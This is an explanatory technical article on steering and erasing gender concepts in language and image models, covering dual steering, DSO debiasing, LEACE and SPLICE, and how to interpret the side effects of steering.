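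ChatGPT wrote contexts that "king" should complete, and the researchers kept only those for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" as the most likely next word, such as "Long live the", "The lion is the" and "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the". For each context, they tracked the log odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king". The male⇒female vector raised the first without changing the second. The vector for capital letters raised only the second, and the French⇒Spanish vector changed neither.

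At a given strength, the vector shifts the log odds of a word pair by the same amount in all 15 contexts, so the experiment measures one dot product per pair rather than running 15 separate tests. The dot product for "King" and "king" came out near zero, which is still informative because the algebra doesn't require it.

The context does affect which word ranks first. After "Long live the", "queen" was the most likely word from half strength onwards. At full strength, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women", and "king" was no longer among them.

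Steering had a side effect in another context. It changed the most likely word after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" from "king" to "woman", with "queen" second. "Man" had not been among the top five before, so steering seems to have removed some of the royalty along with the maleness. At half strength the top word was "her", which Park and colleagues count among the words that reflect the concept, but after "a" it is probably the start of "hereditary". Theorem 2.5 doesn't rule out either effect, because it covers only the odds within a pair.

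The test is also narrow. It uses four chosen words ("king", "queen", "King" and "Queen") and changes only the final vector, after the model's last layer. None of the 27 concepts is an occupation.

### Mathematicians, nurses and deer

A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had changed a person's sex in pictures while trying to keep the person's profession the same. They used Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step it computes a *score*, a vector that points towards images that fit the prompt better.

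Their method uses the difference between the scores for "a man" and "a woman" as the direction for sex. It then takes the score for "a portrait of a mathematician" and replaces only the part along this direction with the corresponding part for "a person". The portraits, which had almost all shown men, now showed both men and women. For "a portrait of a nurse", the researchers inserted the average of "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", which produced androgynous figures. They show sample pictures but no counts, so we can't tell how often the edited portraits still showed the right profession.

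They measured a different pair of concepts more carefully. They combined seven artistic styles with seven subjects that rarely appear in them, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters compared the results for all 49 combinations:

| Judged most faithful to both style and subject | Share |
|---|---|
| Editing only the style part of the score | 47.6% |
| Adding the whole score for the style | 16.4% |
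| Asking for both in the prompt | 16.2% |
| All three were bad | 19.8% |

The comparison with the second method matters more here than the comparison with prompting, which is mostly of historical interest because it depends on how well one early generator followed instructions. Adding the whole score for a style also adds whatever usually accompanies that style, and restricting the edit to one part of the score avoids some of this.

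The method failed when the researchers took the direction for sex from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and applied it to the nurse. They attribute this to a lack of causal separability under their strict definition. Sex and species are separable under Park and colleagues' definition, so separability in that sense doesn't guarantee that one direction works everywhere. The direction from "a man" and "a woman" worked on portraits, so the failure doesn't show that sex and profession are entangled.

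### Why a straight step disturbs other words

In their 2026 work on softmax, Park and colleagues criticise tests like the one with "king" and "queen", including their own, because stable log odds don't imply stable probabilities. They call the usual method, adding a multiple of one fixed vector to λ, *Euclidean steering*.

A model with three words shows the problem. Suppose that "father" has the vector (−1, 0), "mother" (1, 0) and "friend" (0, 1), and that the context vector is (−2.2, 0). Steering from male to female adds a multiple of (1, 0):

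| Context vector | Father | Mother | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (−2.2, 0) | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| Halfway with a straight step, (0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Halfway with dual steering, (0, −1.52) | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| End, (2.2, 0) | 1% | 89% | 10% |

The score of "friend" stays constant during the straight step. But halfway along, "father" has lost most of its score and "mother" has not gained much, so "friend" has a third of the probability. Using the inverse covariance of the vocabulary doesn't help, because in this model it gives a steering vector in the same direction, (1, 0).

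Dual steering moves a different quantity in a straight line, the average of all word vectors weighted by their current probabilities:

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y)

At the start, this average is (−0.88, 0.10), where the second entry is the probability of "friend". If we move the average along (1, 0), only the first entry changes, so "friend" stays at 10%. This requires λ to curve away from the straight path, lowering the score of "friend" along the way.

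More generally, dual steering looks for the context vector that has a given reading on a probe β and an output distribution as close as possible to the original. Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that this vector satisfies

φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

for some number t. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P₀‖P), which is the average log ratio of the original probabilities to the new ones.

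If the predictions factorise, this divergence splits into two parts:

D(P₀‖P) = m₀ D(W₀‖W) + D(Z₀‖Z)

W is the split between male and female, and Z is the distribution over everything else, such as whether the word means a parent or a friend. The factor m₀ is the probability, given the original context, of words that come in male–female pairs. With a perfect probe, the target reading fixes W, so the first term is constant. The closest distribution overall is therefore also the one that changes Z least.

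This guarantees the smallest possible off-target change for that probe reading, though the change can still be more than zero. A straight step instead minimises the divergence with the two distributions swapped. The first term is then multiplied by the probability of the paired words *after* steering, so moving probability to "friend" reduces the total.

In practice, the average can't move freely, because it always lies between the word vectors. The algorithm therefore takes many short steps. At each one, it computes the covariance Σ of the word vectors under the current probabilities, solves

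(Σ + 0.005 I) v = β

and moves λ a little way along v. The small constant makes the matrix invertible.

### What dual steering achieved

Park and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-3-4B, where they changed verb forms and switched English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. While steering the target concept to a probability of 99.99%, they measured the total probability of the paired words, the divergence in Z, and changes in the ranking of the off-target words.

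Both methods reached the target, but dual steering did better on all three measures in the main comparisons. In one text that continued with "maintain" or "operate", steering towards "maintains" and "operates" with a straight step temporarily gave much of the probability to the word "to". For the caption "a photo of one cat", steering towards dogs with a straight step temporarily made a picture of both a cat and a dog the best match, whereas dual steering changed the best match directly from pictures of cats to pictures of dogs.

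The straight step sometimes worked well too. When its direction was the average difference between context vectors, the step kept the total probability of the paired words fairly stable for several concepts, although it could reorder the off-target words. The choice of test contexts also made a clean result more likely, because the researchers chose contexts where three verb forms (or three words in the relevant language) had at least 70% of the probability.

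The assumption of a perfect probe failed in the experiments, where steered vectors usually gave the target concept a lower probability than real contexts with the same probe reading. A probe that has learned to use occupation as a sign of gender would cause a worse problem, because dual steering would then find the smallest change that satisfies the wrong probe.

Dual steering extends the causal inner product more than it replaces it. If every word were equally likely, the first step (without the small constant) would be the inverse vocabulary covariance times the probe β, which is the 2024 formula with β in place of the concept direction. But dual steering doesn't define when two concepts are separable or supply the probe, though a concept direction from word pairs could serve as one.

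Another difference is that the 2024 vector is designed to keep certain log odds constant in every context, while dual steering keeps the probabilities as close as possible to those of one context. The 2026 experiments steer along average differences and don't include the 2024 vector, so they don't show which method works better.

### From one word to a whole text

A clean change in the next word may have little effect on longer texts. *When Language Representations Interact* also tests steering vectors for its language contrasts. The log odds moved roughly steadily in the expected direction as the steering strength increased, but control over generated text remained limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the tokeniser splits words.

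The two findings are easy to reconcile. If the odds of "roi" over "king" are 1 to 10,000, adding 5 to the log odds multiplies the odds by 148, which is a large effect, but "king" is still 67 times as likely. A French sentence also needs many such choices in a row, and most French words are split into several tokens.

Many researchers steer at earlier layers instead, where the model can still process the change, but steering there can fail even when the concept is detectable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares how well a small neural network and the model's own output step can each identify a concept at a given layer. At a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the network scored above 0.7 for all five families of factual concepts, but the output step scored zero, and steering had no effect. In Llama-8B, steering raised the probability of a target continent by 0.77, but for concepts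 related to odd and even numbers the change was typically below 0.01.

An edit that leaves occupation unchanged is evidence of separability only if it also changes gender, because an edit with no effect at all would leave occupation unchanged too.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) reports experiments that changed gender in full sentences. The researchers looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences. They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in one of these forms while switching off the neurons for the other two. The rewritten sentences moved towards the intended form, kept their meaning, and slipped into the other forms less than with two earlier methods.

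Most of these neurons were in the first one to three layers, far from the final vector that Park and colleagues edited. The experiment shows that the models can change gender while keeping the meaning stable. But the prompt asked for both, so we can't attribute either result to the neurons alone.

### A smaller average gap can hide a larger bias

Research on gender and occupation usually aims to stop the model from using one to guess the other. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that answer questions about images. They showed each model a man and a woman with the same job and asked, for example, "Who is the doctor?" An unbiased model would choose each half the time.

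For each occupation, the researchers subtracted the share of answers that go against the stereotype from the share that follow it. The *stereotype gap* is the average of these differences over the dataset, and the *per-occupation bias* is the average of their absolute values.

Suppose the differences for three equally common occupations are 60, 0 and −6 percentage points. The stereotype gap is 18 and the per-occupation bias is 22. If steering pushes every occupation by 10 points against the stereotype, the differences become 50, −10 and −16. The gap falls to 8, but the bias rises to 25. A single vector that pushes all occupations the same way can therefore reduce the average gap while creating new imbalances.

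Something like this happened in Gemma-3-12B with contrastive activation addition (CAA), a standard method that adds the average difference between two sets of examples. The researchers' own method, Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), did better:

| Model and method | Per-occupation bias | Stereotype gap | Accuracy when the jobs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, no steering | 26.5% | 18.3% | 95.4% |
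| Gemma-3-12B, CAA | 30.9% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, DSO at full strength | 15.0% | 10.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 25.8% | 18.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 28.5% | 22.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DSO at one-fifth strength | 15.4% | 6.6% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DSO at full strength | 8.7% | 0.1% | 80.0% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that existing methods reduce the stereotype gap but often worsen the per-occupation bias, though their main results support a weaker claim. Across five models and two earlier steering methods, the gap narrowed in seven of ten cases. The bias rose in four of those seven, but only the increase in Gemma-3-12B was larger than its standard error. In text-only models, the earlier methods reduced both measures.

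DSO uses reinforcement learning to find a small rescaling and shift for individual neurons, without starting from a direction for gender. An answer receives a reward of −1 if it follows the model's dominant tendency for that occupation, whether stereotypical or not, and +1 if it goes against it, which encourages balance within each occupation. A penalty keeps the number of changed neurons small, and a constraint keeps the model's outputs close to the original.

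The last column of the table comes closest to a test of separability. It covers pictures of a man and a woman with *different* jobs, where the model has to recognise the occupation. In Gemma-3-12B, the influence of gender fell by over 40% with no loss of accuracy, so the model can evidently recognise jobs while relying less on gender. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell to 80%. Gender and occupation may be harder to separate in that model, or the intervention may just have been too strong, since a milder version removed 40% of the bias with almost no loss of accuracy.

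In the text experiments, language models had to say whom a pronoun referred to. DSO reduced the bias of Qwen2.5-3B from 60.4% to 5.9%. Accuracy on unambiguous sentences rose from 88.5% to 99.7%, but the model also answered "don't know" to 45.6% of them, up from 13.6%. The accuracy figures apparently leave out these answers. If they do, the share of unambiguous sentences the model got right fell from about 76% to 54%. For Qwen2.5-7B, DSO reduced bias from 53.5% to 6.6%, while "don't know" answers rose only from 10.9% to 17.9%.

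### Removing one concept and protecting another

Erasure deletes a concept, whereas steering changes its value. Two well-known erasure methods, SAL and LEACE, make the covariance between a model's vectors and the concept zero, so that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. SAL uses an orthogonal projection to remove the direction that covaries with the concept, while LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible on average.

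SPLICE, the method introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, meets the same requirement of zero linear predictability. It adds a second one, that the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label must stay exactly as it was. If P is the matrix applied to the vectors, Σ_z their covariance with the concept and Σ_y their covariance with the task, then

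PΣ_z = 0 and PΣ_y = Σ_y

Suppose each vector contains only gender (1 for a woman, −1 for a man) and job (1 for a nurse, −1 for a carpenter), with the correlation of 0.6 from the first example. Removing gender gives:

| Person | Original (gender, job) | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (0.38, 0.63) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (1.5, 2.5) |
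| Female carpenter | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (−1.5, −2.5) |
| Male carpenter | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (−0.38, −0.63) |

Both results contain only the number job − 0.6 × gender from the earlier example, represented differently in the two coordinates. A linear classifier trained from scratch on either result would make the same predictions. The paper proves this for any two projections that remove the same directions, as long as training doesn't penalize large weights.

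The difference matters when the later parts of the model are unchanged. In the original vectors, the job coordinate of nurses averages 1. After LEACE it averages 0.64, because most nurses in this text are women, and LEACE gives female nurses the value 0.4. SPLICE restores the average to 1, which is the average the later parts of the model were trained on.

But SPLICE also restores the covariance between the *gender* coordinate and the job. In the table, that coordinate is positive for all nurses and negative for all carpenters. If a later layer still uses it to represent gender, the model will treat nurses as women and carpenters as men, with male nurses treated as the most female. So protecting occupation while erasing gender could leave the stereotype in place, even though no linear classifier can predict gender.

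The paper's language experiment avoids this problem by choosing different concepts. It removes how strongly people *associate* a job with men and protects the gender that the word itself states, as in "waitress". The researchers gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how much each kind of information multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect:

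| Model and method | Factor for stereotype | Factor for stated gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept the most information about stated gender. The paper describes this information as preserved or increased, but in Llama 3 8B the factor for stated gender fell by 29%. The increase in Llama 2 7B is a side effect. Stereotype and stated gender are probably correlated across job titles. If so, the effect of stated gender has to grow when the stereotype no longer contributes, because SPLICE preserves the total covariance with stated gender.

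In a second test, the models had to work out which of two workers a pronoun referred to. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of three Llama models, mainly on sentences that go against the stereotype. The researchers made all these edits to the last layer, and SPLICE sometimes failed when they applied it to middle layers.

### What a side effect proves

Steering often has side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steers chat models on one kind of safety-related behaviour and measures the others. Of 990 off-target results, 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 stayed the same. The benchmark calls the overall size of these changes "entanglement", but this score doesn't show that the model is unable to change one behaviour without the other.

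*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the word for any two directions that aren't orthogonal, such as those for gender and professional position. It states that only orthogonal features can change independently. This is true if one steers with the concept direction itself. In the four-word model, the directions for gender and job are 45 degrees apart, but adding (1, −1) changes the gender without changing the odds of a nurse over a carpenter.

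Entanglement in the stricter sense is one possible cause of a side effect. The model may be unable to represent a change in gender without a change in occupation, as with the single shared score.

The steering vector can also be badly estimated. For example, it may include a step from carpenter to nurse because most of the women in the examples are nurses. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) deliberately mixes examples of a second behaviour into the data for the first, and the steering vector tilted towards the second behaviour. A more robust way of averaging partly corrected the tilt when the behaviours were uncorrelated or opposed, but could make it worse when they were correlated.

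The third possible cause is that the edit changed only the intended concept, but a later layer used a learned correlation to change the other. For example, if a text doesn't state a woman's job and an edit at an early layer changes her gender to male, "nurse" should become less likely, just as it would if someone changed "she" to "he" in the text.

A few further experiments can help to distinguish these causes:

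| Cause of a change in occupation | With a vector from balanced examples | With the job stated in the text | With an edit after the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Remains | Remains | Remains, if the final vector is entangled |
| Badly estimated vector | Disappears | Usually remains | Remains |
| Later layer uses a correlation | Remains | Mostly disappears | Disappears |

These expectations are for clear cases, but several causes can operate at once. The second column also depends on knowing which other traits, such as age, to balance.

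Separability is also easier to show than entanglement. One edit that reliably changes gender and leaves the stated occupation alone shows that the model can separate the two in those contexts. If a vector changes both, that shows only that this particular vector affects both. Showing entanglement would require ruling out every other edit, including nonlinear edits and edits spread across several layers, and none of these experiments does that.
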